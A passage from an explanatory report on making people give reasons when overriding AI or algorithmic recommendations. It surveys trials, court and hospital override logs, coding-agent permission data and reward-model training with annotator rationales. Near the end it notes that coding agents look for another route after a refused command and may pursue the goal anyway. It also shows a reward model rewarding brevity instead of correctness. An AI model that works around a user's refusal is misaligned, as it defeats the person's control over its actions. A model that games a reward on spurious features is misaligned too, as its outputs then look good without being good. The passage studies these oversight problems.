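The gap between the justification group and the control group shrank from about 8 points to about 2. According to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, only the clinicians in the peer comparison group still did significantly better than the control group. They had received regular emails comparing their prescribing with that of the clinicians who prescribed the fewest unnecessary antibiotics.

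*Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (Northwestern Feinberg School of Medicine, 2017) reports the researchers' explanation that the emails made careful prescribing part of how clinicians saw themselves, while the justifications depended on a prompt. This is roughly what the threshold model predicts. The prompt makes prescribing take more effort but doesn't change what clinicians believe about antibiotics, so prescribing rises again when the prompt is removed. If writing justifications had taught clinicians much, more of the effect should have lasted. Linder advised keeping such interventions permanently. Reviewers in an organization that uses AI would likewise have to keep writing reasons for as long as the organization wanted the effect. A monthly report on their accuracy might also change their behavior, without adding work to any single decision.

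In the trial, the alert reminded clinicians of the guideline, the writing took effort, and colleagues could read what the clinicians wrote. A text box on an AI system may not combine all three, and the trial doesn't show how much each contributed.

It also dealt with a kind of override that was unusually easy to judge. Guidelines had already established that patients with these diagnoses don't need antibiotics, and the computer screened out many of the exceptions, so a clinician who saw the alert was probably making a mistake. Discouraging her was therefore safer than discouraging the shop's reviewer, who is needed because nobody has established in advance which of the AI's drafts are right.

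The trial's main measure rested on the same assumption. It counted every antibiotic in these visits as inappropriate, so if a clinician had prescribed one for a good reason, after noticing something unusual about the patient, the prescription would have counted as an error. A study of AI overrides that counted every disagreement as a mistake would always find that friction helps.

### Limits on the number of overrides

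An organization can also make people more selective without asking them for reasons. *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on this with 553 vending machine workers in China. Their employer runs more than 59,000 machines and uses an AI system to decide how much of each product to stock. The researchers randomly assigned the workers to three groups. One group couldn't change the system's decisions, another could change them freely, and the third could lower the quantity for at most two products per machine.

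Workers who could change anything reduced the stock in the machines by 1.95%, which saves money, but sales also fell by 1.19%. Workers who could override only two products reduced stock by 1.28% without hurting sales. They kept about two-thirds of the savings because they chose better products to override. Experienced workers benefited most from the limit, perhaps because they knew best which two to pick.

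The limited group did better than the group with no overrides, so the workers must have had useful information that the system lacked. But when they could override without limits, they also made too many changes that weren't worth making.

*Budgeting Discretion* (2026) works out the theory behind such a limit. A person has *K* overrides to use over *T* periods. Each one she uses leaves one fewer for later, so she gives something up by overriding even though nothing else is required of her. If most overrides bring modest gains but a few bring very large ones, she should save them for those rare cases. The paper also reports that caseworkers directed more overrides toward a program when people had recently left it and freed up places. This fits the idea that people override more when they give up less by doing so, though free places also make it possible to grant more requests.

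A limit and a required reason discourage different corrections. Suppose a vending worker can estimate the gain from each possible override, and that writing a reason takes effort equal to 3 units of gain.

| Gains from possible overrides on one machine | Overrides with a required reason | Overrides with a limit of two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9, 6, 2, 1 | 9 and 6 | 9 and 6 |
| 2 | None | 2 |
| 8, 8, 8, 8 | All four | Two of the four |

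Both rules give the same result on the first machine. On the second, only the required reason prevents a small but useful change. The third machine might be in a school that has closed for the holidays, where everything the system recommends is too much. The worker knows this and could explain it in four words, but the limit lets her fix only half of it. A limit suits systems whose mistakes are scattered and fairly small, but it is a bad idea when a system can go badly wrong in many places at once or when a single missed error can injure someone.

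A limit on overrides also doesn't depend on how well people write. The interviewer who can't explain his judgment of an applicant could still use one of his overrides, but the employer wouldn't learn why.

A company that can measure results may be able to block only the overrides likely to do badly. *Human Machine Interaction in Pricing*, by Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, studies the online fashion retailer Zalando, where algorithms set most prices and managers can override them. In one experiment, overrides with poor profit forecasts were blocked, and profits rose significantly. Managers whose overrides looked promising had no extra work. This approach requires a good forecast of which overrides will fail and a result, such as profit, to check the forecast against, so an employer that can't tell which job applicants would have done well couldn't use it.

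### Making it harder to follow the AI

So far, the extra cost has fallen on the person who disagrees. Two experiments made it less comfortable or less convenient to agree.

In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) had 220 people sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "oven". After each answer, they saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time. Everyone then joined a short video call to learn whether they had won a bonus, which depended only on accuracy. Half knew from the start that a researcher on the call would also review how often they had followed the AI and compare that with the average.

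| | Ordinary call | Call that reviewed AI use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 44.0% | 39.5% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed with them | 78.7% | 71.8% |
| Final answer right | 80.9% | 78.2% |

People's first answers were right only about 47% of the time, so nearly everyone would have done better by following the AI more. The prospect of a review made them follow it less, although the review couldn't affect their pay and they would probably never meet the researcher again. Almog calculates that when the review changed people's decisions, they replaced advice that was right 85% of the time with their own answers, which were right about 25% of the time. Before the call, 42 people in the reviewed group said it made them uncomfortable, compared with 27 in the other group.

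Participants in this experiment didn't have to write anything, so it isolates one part of a reason requirement, which is people knowing that somebody will look at their choices. It doesn't show that an audience always makes people disagree with AI more. The researcher reviewed how often participants agreed with it, which may have made agreeing feel lazy. If a supervisor reads only the explanations for rejected outputs, rejecting an output attracts attention, and people may do it less. Almog acknowledges that concern about one's image could push people either way. If only rejections require a reason, that concern would probably add to the effort of typing, making *c* larger than the typing time suggests.

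*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) required extra effort before people saw the AI's advice. It is the source of the "cognitive forcing functions" that Vasconcelos and colleagues discuss. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary versions, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the three forcing versions, people had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first.

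None of these steps charges people for agreeing as such. But when a suggestion is already on the screen, accepting it is the quickest way to finish, and the three designs took away some of that advantage. The results for identifying the ingredient were as follows:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
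| Accepted the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right answer overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs, which required extra work to get the AI's advice, led people to accept far fewer wrong suggestions. People's overall accuracy hardly changed, so they must have rejected more good suggestions. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that people's accuracy on the other three-quarters fell from about 72% to about 67%. Beck and colleagues found the reverse. When rejecting an output took extra work, people missed more errors but spoiled fewer good outputs, and their overall accuracy also changed little.

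Accuracy is therefore little help in deciding where to put the extra work, and the choice depends on which mistake is worse. If a missed error can injure a patient, a hospital has more to gain from a step before the AI's suggestion than from a text box that appears when someone disagrees with it. But even with the forcing designs, people did much worse than those without AI on the questions the AI got wrong.

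The forcing designs have drawbacks. People rated them as more complex, and the more somebody liked and trusted a version, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. The designs also helped some people more than others. Among participants who enjoy mental effort, the share who found both the right ingredient and the best replacement despite a wrong suggestion rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Requiring a reason might divide reviewers in the same way, if those who enjoy mental effort write useful explanations and the others enter whatever is quickest. Clinicians in some hospitals have typed nonsense into required-reason boxes.

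### Which corrections are worth losing

Adding a cost to corrections removes some of them, and whether this helps depends on how many of the removed ones were right. Call that share *q*. Losing a correction that was right costs *L*, the harm from a missed error, and losing one that was wrong saves *F*, the harm from a spoiled output. The organization is better off, before it counts the writing time or the value of the reasons, when

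Friction can improve her decisions only if she is wrong about something. She may be overconfident, as the forecasters were. Suppose she thinks each draft in a group has a 25% chance of being wrong, but only 10% are. If missing an error does 5 units of harm and spoiling a correct draft does 1, rejecting one of these drafts prevents 5 units of harm 10% of the time and causes 1 unit the other 90%, for an average net harm of 0.4 units. Requiring a reason makes up for her overconfidence if it stops her from rejecting these drafts. It also helps if it stops a person from changing things to look busy, or a doctor from prescribing an antibiotic that the guidelines rule out.

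When a person knows something the system doesn't, the same requirement does damage, because many of the corrections she drops would have been right. The exception is knowledge that is easy to state, such as a promotion date, because people will keep making those corrections. The experiments provide the least evidence about the hardest case, in which someone has good grounds for overriding a system but can't put them into words. Beck and colleagues' participants had all the relevant numbers on the screen, Goodwin's forecasters could name the event, and the vending workers didn't have to explain anything.

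An organization can test how a text box affects its own reviewers by giving a random half of them the text box and the other half the plain button, then having experts check a sample of each group's outputs. It should repeat the test when its AI system improves, because a text box that was harmful last year may now mostly prevent mistaken corrections.

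## Records from courts, hospitals and public agencies

Judges, caseworkers and doctors were overriding software recommendations well before chatbots became common, and many had to give a reason. Their records cover millions of real decisions, far more than any of the experiments. But an organization that starts asking for reasons usually asks everyone at once, so its records don't show what the same people would have done if nobody had asked.

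### Bail by phone in Kentucky

Kentucky began requiring reasons for some bail decisions but not others, so researchers can compare the two. A court employee interviewed each newly arrested person and phoned a judge, who set bail within a few minutes. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 of these decisions from 2011 to 2013. Throughout that time, a checklist predicted whether the defendant would miss court or face a new arrest. A score of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Judges could hear the risk level but not the score.

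In June 2011 a new state law recommended "lenient bail", meaning release without payment, for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges could still demand money if they gave a reason, and saying "flight risk" to the court employee on the phone was enough. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, so judges had nothing to override.

Before the law, judges granted lenient bail to 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. Afterwards that share rose by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, an increase of about half. Albright then looked at marginal cases, where the score fell close to the line between moderate and high risk:

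1. After the law, defendants just below the line were 12.7 points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it.
2. The recommendation didn't cause all of that gap. Judges also heard "moderate" instead of "high", and defendants just above the line more often had a felony conviction. Before the law, when there was no recommendation, the gap was already 6.5 points.
3. Subtracting one gap from the other leaves 6.2 points. Just above the line, 16% of defendants got lenient bail, so this is an increase of about 40%.
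4. The law also made judges hear the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimates that they had already used it in about 80% of cases, so part of the 6.2 points may come from the remaining 20%. That can account for about 1.6 points at most, which leaves 4.6, or an increase of roughly 30%.

Albright concludes that the recommendations raised lenient bail by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Judges can't have learned much about the defendants from the recommendations, because most judges were already using the risk levels. Lenient bail rose by about 15 points even for people with minor charges and no risk factors, whom any judge could see were low risk.

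Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a defendant commits a crime after release, a judge who followed the recommendation can blame the legislature. Going against a tool can endanger a career. After a defendant with low bail committed a lethal crime, a Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail didn't fit the risk assessment.

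But the requirement to give reasons would also make judges more lenient, and it took effect together with the recommendation, for the same defendants. In the threshold model, protection from blame lowers the judge's own loss from releasing the wrong person, while the requirement adds the effort of explaining, *c*, to setting money bail. Albright's model has a term for blame but none for this effort, so the 30% to 40% combines the two effects.

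The effort of giving a reason probably mattered less, since the judge was already on the phone and needed only a couple of words. If lenient bail rose from 31% to about 46%, judges still overrode more than half of the recommendations, so having to give a reason can't have deterred them much. A state could measure the effect of requiring reasons by making the same recommendation everywhere and asking for reasons only in randomly chosen counties.

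These figures show that judges became more lenient, but not whether their decisions improved. Bail decisions are hard to evaluate because nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have missed court if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) developed a way around this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. These judges seem to have made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to have overreacted less to dramatic events.

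A rule that discouraged overrides at random would therefore improve most of these judges' decisions and worsen those of the best tenth. But a requirement to give reasons wouldn't discourage them at random. A good judge who knows something specific about the defendant can state it in a sentence, but a bad judge who has just read about a terrible crime can also type "danger to the public". The study compares judges with an algorithm and doesn't test a reason requirement, so it doesn't show which judges one would deter.

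### The Home Office's immigration tool

The UK Home Office's "Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases" (IPIC) tool suggests what immigration action an official should consider next, and requires a reason only if the official rejects the suggestion. A rejection also stays open to change for longer than an acceptance. Privacy International learned of the reason requirement from training material it obtained through freedom of information requests. The organization argues that officials with heavy backlogs will rubber-stamp the tool's suggestions because accepting is less work.

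The Home Office's answer appears in *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator for data protection and freedom of information. The Home Office said that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for how many they accept or reject. It also said that IPIC only suggests which cases to prioritize, not whether to grant an application or bail. The Commissioner accepted this account and ruled that the Home Office could withhold parts of its documents, but the case did not address whether the tool's design favors acceptance.

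Both sides could be right about the pressure on officials. Even a caseworker with no quota for acceptances has a queue to clear, and she can clear it faster by skipping explanations.

But according to the Home Office's answer, accepting a recommendation doesn't carry it out, because an official still has to enter the action in a separate casework system. This weakens the criticism, since rejecting may be the quicker way to finish a case if entering the action takes longer than typing a reason. The threshold model depends on the difference in effort between accepting and rejecting, and a text box for rejections doesn't show which takes more effort.

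In August 2025 Privacy International asked the Commissioner to rule on the design of IPIC and a tool for reviewing electronic monitoring. Its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* alleges that "design nudges" lead officials to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, and that some decisions may be effectively automated, which data protection law restricts. As of May 2026, the organization's page on the complaint reported no outcome.

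The override rate alone can't resolve the dispute. The Home Office would need experienced caseworkers to reassess a random sample of accepted recommendations. It would also need to remove the text box for some officials to test whether the box makes a difference.

### Job counsellors in Poland

Override rates can fall very low when several things discourage overrides at once. In Poland, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three profiles using 24 questions. The software filled in eight answers from existing records, and a counsellor filled in the rest during an interview. About a third of the unemployed ended up in the third profile, which shut them out of most forms of help, and they couldn't appeal.

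Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counsellors could change the profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases. Even so, 49.3% of counsellors had done it at least once. These figures are consistent if nearly all counsellors used the option rarely, since 0.58% of an average caseload of 234 people is between one and two changes per counsellor.

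Counsellors had to type a justification for any change they made. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, this was one reason they were reluctant to make changes, because typing took time and the ministry could inspect the changes. The software also displayed a reminder, highlighted in green, that it registered every change.

In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, which gave counsellors about 20 seconds for each question they had to fill in. EDPS reported that some local managers also discouraged or prohibited changes. A later study of the same system, *How Context Matters*, groups the influences on counsellors' oversight into policy, organization, professional role and technology. The text box is a small part of that list, and all the influences acted on the same people at once, so the override rate doesn't show how many changes the box prevented.

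The 0.58% override rate limits how many errors counsellors can have fixed this way. If 5% of the profiles were wrong, counsellors corrected at most 0.58 ÷ 5, or about 12%, of them, even if every change was a good one. At least 88% of the wrong profiles therefore went uncorrected. If only 1% were wrong, at least 42% of those went uncorrected. An organization needs only its override rate and a rough estimate of how often its system fails to make the same calculation.

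But counsellors could also influence the result by deciding how to phrase each question and which preset answer came closest to what the person said. The list of obstacles to finding work had no entry for homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" when the problem was that employers wanted an address, and "lack of job search skills and self-presentation" when it was hygiene. Another strategy was to make sure a homeless person landed in the third profile whatever the program calculated.

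Choosing an answer required no justification and triggered no warning. A counsellor who disagreed with a profile could change an answer instead of overriding the result, and the override log would not record it. Requiring reasons at one step may push corrections to an earlier step where no reasons are required. An auditor would then see a low override rate and conclude that people agree with the system, while a developer would receive false data about the job seekers.

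### Four million overrides at two hospitals

Hospital logs often record why clinicians overrode a software warning, as well as the override itself. At two hospitals in Riyadh, software checked each prescription against a set of rules and warned clinicians about problems such as duplicate drugs and allergies. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, counted 4.4 million alerts from June 2015 to December 2017. Clinicians overrode 4.2 million of them, or 95%. For each override, they had to choose a reason from a menu and could then add a comment in free text.

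| What clinicians entered | Share of overrides |
| --- | --- |
| "Physician approved override" | 43.4% |
| "No overridden reason selected" | 37.7% |
| "Physician reviewed drug interaction" | 7.8% |
| "Physician clinical judgement" | 5.5% |
| Other menu entries | 5.4% |
| Free text | 0.3% |

Clinicians could meet the requirement without giving a reason by choosing "No overridden reason selected" from the menu. The free-text box received 13,461 entries, and 68% of them were nonsense, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Some of the rest were barely more informative, such as "allowed by doctor".

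The clinicians were only partly to blame, because the menu's entries recorded who had considered the alert but not what they found. A doctor who knew that the patient had taken the drug safely for years had no entry for that reason. Each choice carried about 1.9 bits of information, out of a possible 3.6 if clinicians had used the eleven entries and the text box equally often. But most of those bits only distinguished between different ways of saying "a doctor decided".

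If picking an entry from the menu took three seconds, clinicians spent about 3,500 hours doing so over two and a half years.

The override rate was 95%, but many of the alerts were pointless. For example, a doctor who ordered nine milligrams of warfarin as a combination of tablet strengths could set off several duplicate-drug alerts. Two clinical pharmacists checked 307 overrides against patients' records and judged 79.5% appropriate. That figure isn't an estimate for all 4.2 million, because the sample contained similar numbers of most alert types, while four-fifths of all alerts were about duplicates.

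The pharmacists were more critical of allergy overrides, approving 62% of those for ordinary drug allergy alerts and 43% of those for new drug allergies. The sample included just 37 of each, but a mistaken allergy override can kill a patient. An auditor who read "physician approved override" in the log couldn't have told a dangerous override from a sensible one.

The log also doesn't show whether the menu led clinicians to override less often, since they had to use it for every override. It can't have prevented many overrides, because any it prevented would be among the alerts clinicians accepted, and there were only about 215,000 of those.

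When software requires a reason for one way of declining but not for another, some people will choose the one that doesn't require a reason. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied an alert that suggested blood pressure treatment for patients with kidney disease. It appeared 1,243 times, as soon as a doctor opened the patient's chart, and doctors had to respond before they could continue. They overrode it 59.6% of the time, which required choosing a reason from a menu, and clicked "remind me next visit", which required no reason, another 14.6% of the time.

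Samal and colleagues say the reminder may have been a workaround, though some doctors may really have wanted to come back to the matter. Since no group of doctors had to give a reason for postponing, the figures can't separate the two explanations. Doctors postponed about a tenth of these alerts again at a later visit.

This menu was more useful than the one in Riyadh. Doctors most often said they would measure the blood pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient, so they seem to have understood the advice but wanted to wait. Some of the 98 free-text comments contained medical facts, such as an earlier allergic reaction to the suggested drug. One was just "x", and another was a complaint in capital letters that the alert was stopping the doctor from starting the visit.

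Making people respond can also lead them to accept too much. In four cases, doctors appear to have mistakenly ordered a drug from the alert. One patient discovered the mistake when a visit summary listed a medication they had never taken.

### Comments that exposed broken alerts

Even if most stated reasons are worthless, collecting them can be worthwhile when the good ones point to a fault that affects thousands of decisions. At Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, a student researcher noticed by chance that some clinicians had typed furious comments when they overrode alerts. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) then checked whether the clinicians were right.

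One alert warned that a patient on the heart drug digoxin had low potassium or no recent potassium test. Clinicians objected with comments like "Inappropriate warning as K is 4.3" (K is potassium). The researchers found that the alert misfired whenever the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number. After staff fixed the rule, the alert went from appearing 977 times a week to 474.

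Another alert recommended a beta blocker for patients already taking one, because the rule's list of beta blockers left out carvedilol. One clinician answered, "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" Another wrote, "you are stupid". A third alert called for blood tests for patients on cyclosporine but didn't distinguish pills from eye drops, which don't require the test.

Of the 282 rules that had produced alerts, 120 had at least ten comments. The researchers read a sample of 4,868 comments on these rules and compared them with patients' charts. They found 62 broken rules and another 13 that needed improvement, together 26.6% of the 282. They read about 65 comments for each faulty rule they found. They couldn't find faults that nobody had complained about, so the true number may be higher.

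The wording of clinicians' comments identified faulty rules better than the number of comments did. When Aaron and colleagues ranked the rules by how often clinicians commented, only 8 of the top 20 were faulty, compared with about 12 expected from a random ranking. Ranking the rules using a list of irritated words and punctuation put 16 faulty ones in the top 20. A program trained on comments that a researcher had labeled put 17 there, too small an improvement to justify the extra work.

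Clinicians had typed these comments into a field meant for audits, and the hospital hadn't been using them to fix its alerts. Afterwards, the team in charge of the alerts began receiving a daily email with every comment from the previous 24 hours. The comments averaged 25 characters, so people could read them all.

Reading every comment is harder where clinicians write more. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, they left 85,886 comments in a year. For *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) had two physicians and the language model GPT-4 summarize 3,919 comments on eight alerts. Five experts then rated the summaries on a five-point scale without knowing who had written them. They rated GPT-4's summaries as more complete than the physicians' (3.4 against 2.7) and about as clear and accurate. In the abstract, the researchers also describe GPT-4's summaries as more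 useful, but that difference (4.0 against 3.9) didn't meet their own standard for statistical significance.

Summarizing comments should no longer be an obstacle, since GPT-4 is now several generations old. But Liu and colleagues first removed empty and single-character comments and those containing only "ok" or "n/a". Even a perfect summary of the Riyadh log would mostly show that physicians had approved their own overrides. The experts also judged only the summaries, not the repairs that might follow.

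A hospital can find some faults without asking for reasons at every override. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) started from override counts at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. The clinic had about 1,500 different alerts that interrupted staff, and 11 of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. A panel of experts could explain most of these. For example, an alert about unverified medications appeared when doctors opened the list before pharmacists had finished with it.

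The panel didn't recognize one alert, which warned that a patient was under the wrong infection precautions. A sharp rise in overrides in April 2023 had drawn attention to it, but technical staff found no error in the rule. The reasons emerged only in a few interviews with the people who used it. Among other changes, the clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID-19.

Interviewing a handful of people is less disruptive than showing everyone a text box, but interviews work best for faults that cause many overrides. A rule that misfires for one rare disease may never rank high on a list of overridden alerts, though a single comment from the right specialist could expose it. Neither hospital group compared the two methods on the same alerts, so it isn't clear how many of the 75 faulty rules in Boston would have been found without the comments.

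### Approving what a coding agent does

AI coding agents, which write and run code for developers, have created a new kind of log. Many ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users refuse 3% of these requests and reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

The 3% figure alone doesn't show whether users still read the requests, so the company ran a test with a known right answer. An outside vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, so undercorrection was 86%. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

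Removing the text box for reasons doesn't help if people aren't paying attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research on permission prompts in which people paid less attention to a warning the more often they saw it. Perhaps users scrutinize plans more because they see fewer of them, but plans may also contain more to object to.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic also published the result to promote an automatic check that would replace human approval and had blocked 89% of the same commands. In August 2026 it made this check the default for most individual and team subscribers, so later logs will contain fewer human decisions.

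By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had already switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands at least once. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier analysis of the company's usage data, which found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users did so more often, but *From Delegation to Action Approval* notes that they also interrupted the agent more often. They may have learned to let it work and step in when something looks wrong, though people who keep using an agent for hundreds of sessions may also differ from those who give up.

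Anthropic gives no figure for how many refusals came with an explanation. An explanation can matter immediately when the AI is an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, points out that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. Without a reason, the agent can't tell whether the user objected to one command or to the goal behind it. Another route is helpful if she objected only to the command, but if she objected to the goal, the agent may pursue it by other means and she will feel ignored.

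Developers often tell an agent what is wrong when they want it to try again. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public projects. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5%. Nobody required this feedback, but users had a reason to give it because the agent could act on it in the next turn.

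A language model sorted the messages into these categories. The developers had all chosen to publish their sessions, so the figures may not apply to other users. The figures also leave out silent corrections. Only 59% of the code the agents wrote ended up in what users saved to their projects, mainly because users decided not to keep the rest.

### Rejecting code without a word

Developers give fewer explanations when they want nothing more from the agent. On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, anyone can propose a change to a project through a "pull request", which the project's maintainers can accept or close without comment. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, read the discussions of 654 rejected requests and found no explanation for 69.0% of those from AI agents.

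The study's comparison group was 109 requests from people, and maintainers left 62.4% of those unexplained. With so few human requests, the difference from the agents' rate could easily be due to chance, so the lack of explanation probably has little to do with AI. A researcher who looked only at the agents' requests might have blamed contempt for machine-written code. There was some contempt, and one project owner created a "SLOP" label for low-value AI contributions, which gives a reason with a single click.

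Other counts are lower, partly because they define an unexplained rejection differently:

- *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found no explanation for 59 of 92 rejected requests, or 64.1%.
- *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) puts the share at 38.8% for changes that concern security.
- *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) could find no cause for 33.1% of 353 rejections, but it accepted evidence such as a failed automatic test as well as comments.
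- *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that 38% of 600 rejected requests never had a meaningful human review at all.

The last figure shows why not every closed request should be treated as a correction. Some closed because nobody looked at them, and the agent Devin automatically closes its own requests after inactivity. Nakashima and colleagues also found requests that their own authors had closed the same day, without discussion. A model trained to avoid whatever maintainers "rejected" would learn from all of these as if somebody had judged the code bad.

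## Training experiments that use people's stated reasons

A maintainer who closes a pull request without comment gives a model little to learn from. Developers who want reasons have to ask for them or pay annotators to write them, and the same money would buy more labels without reasons. In practice, developers need to know whether a model learns more from an hour of labeling with reasons than from an hour of labeling without them. Most training experiments test the easier question of whether reasons help when the number of labels stays the same.

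### Highlighted passages

In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) taught a program to tell favorable movie reviews from unfavorable ones. One of the researchers went through 1,800 reviews with known verdicts and highlighted phrases that supported each verdict, such as "the romance was enchanting". The average review got between eight and nine highlights.

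The program gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. Ordinary training only requires favorable reviews to score high and unfavorable ones to score low, so the program has to work out for itself which of several hundred words mattered. Zaidan and colleagues added another requirement. They copied each review with one highlighted phrase deleted, and the program had to be surer of the original than of the copy. For a favorable review, this means

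score(original) − score(copy) ≥ μ,

where μ is a margin that the researchers set. The two versions differ only in the deleted words, so the program has to give those words more weight.

With 1,600 training reviews, highlights raised accuracy on 200 test reviews from 88.5% to 92.2%. Highlighting only half of the training reviews gave 91.7%. But a program trained on the highlighted phrases alone did worse than one trained on whole reviews with no highlights.

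Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, then modeled how a person chooses phrases to highlight, so that a program could infer from her highlights what she thinks matters. According to *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010), program-generated highlights help just as much as human ones, at least for judging whether a text is favorable.

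### Comments that become rewritten answers

Highlights suit a program that sorts texts into categories. A language model can also act on a written comment, and Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, used this to turn comments into training data:

1. A language model summarizes a post from the website Reddit.
2. A person writes what is wrong with the summary.
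3. The model writes several new versions, using the comment.
4. A program picks the version that best reflects the comment.
5. Developers train a model to produce that version from the post alone, without seeing the comment.

The researchers wrote comments on 100 draft summaries themselves and trained GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, on the corrected drafts. Evaluators preferred its summaries to the Reddit users' own 51% of the time, compared with 44% when it was trained on the uncorrected drafts. With only 100 test posts, each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

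*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with hired annotators and 5,000 posts. For each post, an annotator commented on one AI summary, chose between two others, and wrote an ideal summary. The annotators' summaries were much better than the Reddit users', so the trained models had a higher standard to beat.

| Model | Preferred to a human summary |
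| --- | --- |
| GPT-3 trained on rewrites based on comments | 31.3% |
| GPT-3 trained on the annotators' own summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 trained on the uncorrected drafts | 27.3% |
| The model that wrote the drafts | 22.5% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the comments' lead over the annotators' own summaries is no larger than its likely error. With only 100 comments, the method did worse than the model that wrote the drafts, the reverse of the 2022 result. Scheurer and colleagues think this is partly because the researchers' comments often stated what the summary should contain, while the annotators' comments varied more.

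Much of the improvement in the rewrites also came from trying again. When the model rewrote a draft without a comment, evaluators preferred the new version 59.4% of the time. With the comment this rose to 63.9%, and picking the best of five rewrites raised it to 69.1%. Today's models are far better both at following comments and at finding faults without them, so it isn't obvious whether comments would now add more or less.

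Training on the annotators' plain choices worked surprisingly well. A reward model trained on 5,000 of them picked the best of 64 summaries for each post, and evaluators preferred its picks to the summaries of any model in the table. This method takes more computing because the system has to write 64 summaries every time. The researchers also combined the two methods by having the reward model pick from 64 summaries written by the comment-trained model. The resulting summaries matched human ones, and evaluators preferred them 50.8% of the time.

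Developers can also use written feedback to rank possible answers instead of rewriting them. Scheurer and colleagues give the example of *Learning New Skills After Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022), which used people's feedback to improve a chatbot that uses the internet.

### A right label for the wrong reason

Why would a reward model need reasons at all, if it already has the right labels? Training with the Bradley-Terry formula penalizes the reward model for each label according to how improbable it made that label. If *d* is the preferred response's score minus the other's, the penalty, or loss, is

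loss = −ln P(preferred over rejected) = ln(1 + e^(−*d*)).

The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.13 when the preferred response scores two points higher. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so the reward model can reduce it using any feature that preferred responses happen to share.

Suppose the shop trains a reward model on pairs of drafts in which the preferred draft always has the right return limit and is always shorter. Here are three reward models that fit those labels equally well:

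| Points for the right limit | Points for being shorter | Loss on each training pair | Chance of preferring a draft that is right but longer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 0.13 | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.13 | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 0.13 | 12% |

More pairs like these wouldn't help. The shop would need pairs in which the right draft is the longer one, or a note from the reviewer that the limit was the problem.

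Many newer reward models write a critique of both responses before choosing the better one. Developers usually train these models by rewarding them when their choice matches the human label, regardless of the critique. Rewarding only the final answer works well for mathematics problems, where a model seldom reaches the right number through bad reasoning. But a model choosing between two responses will be right half the time by guessing.

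### Rewarding critiques that resemble human ones

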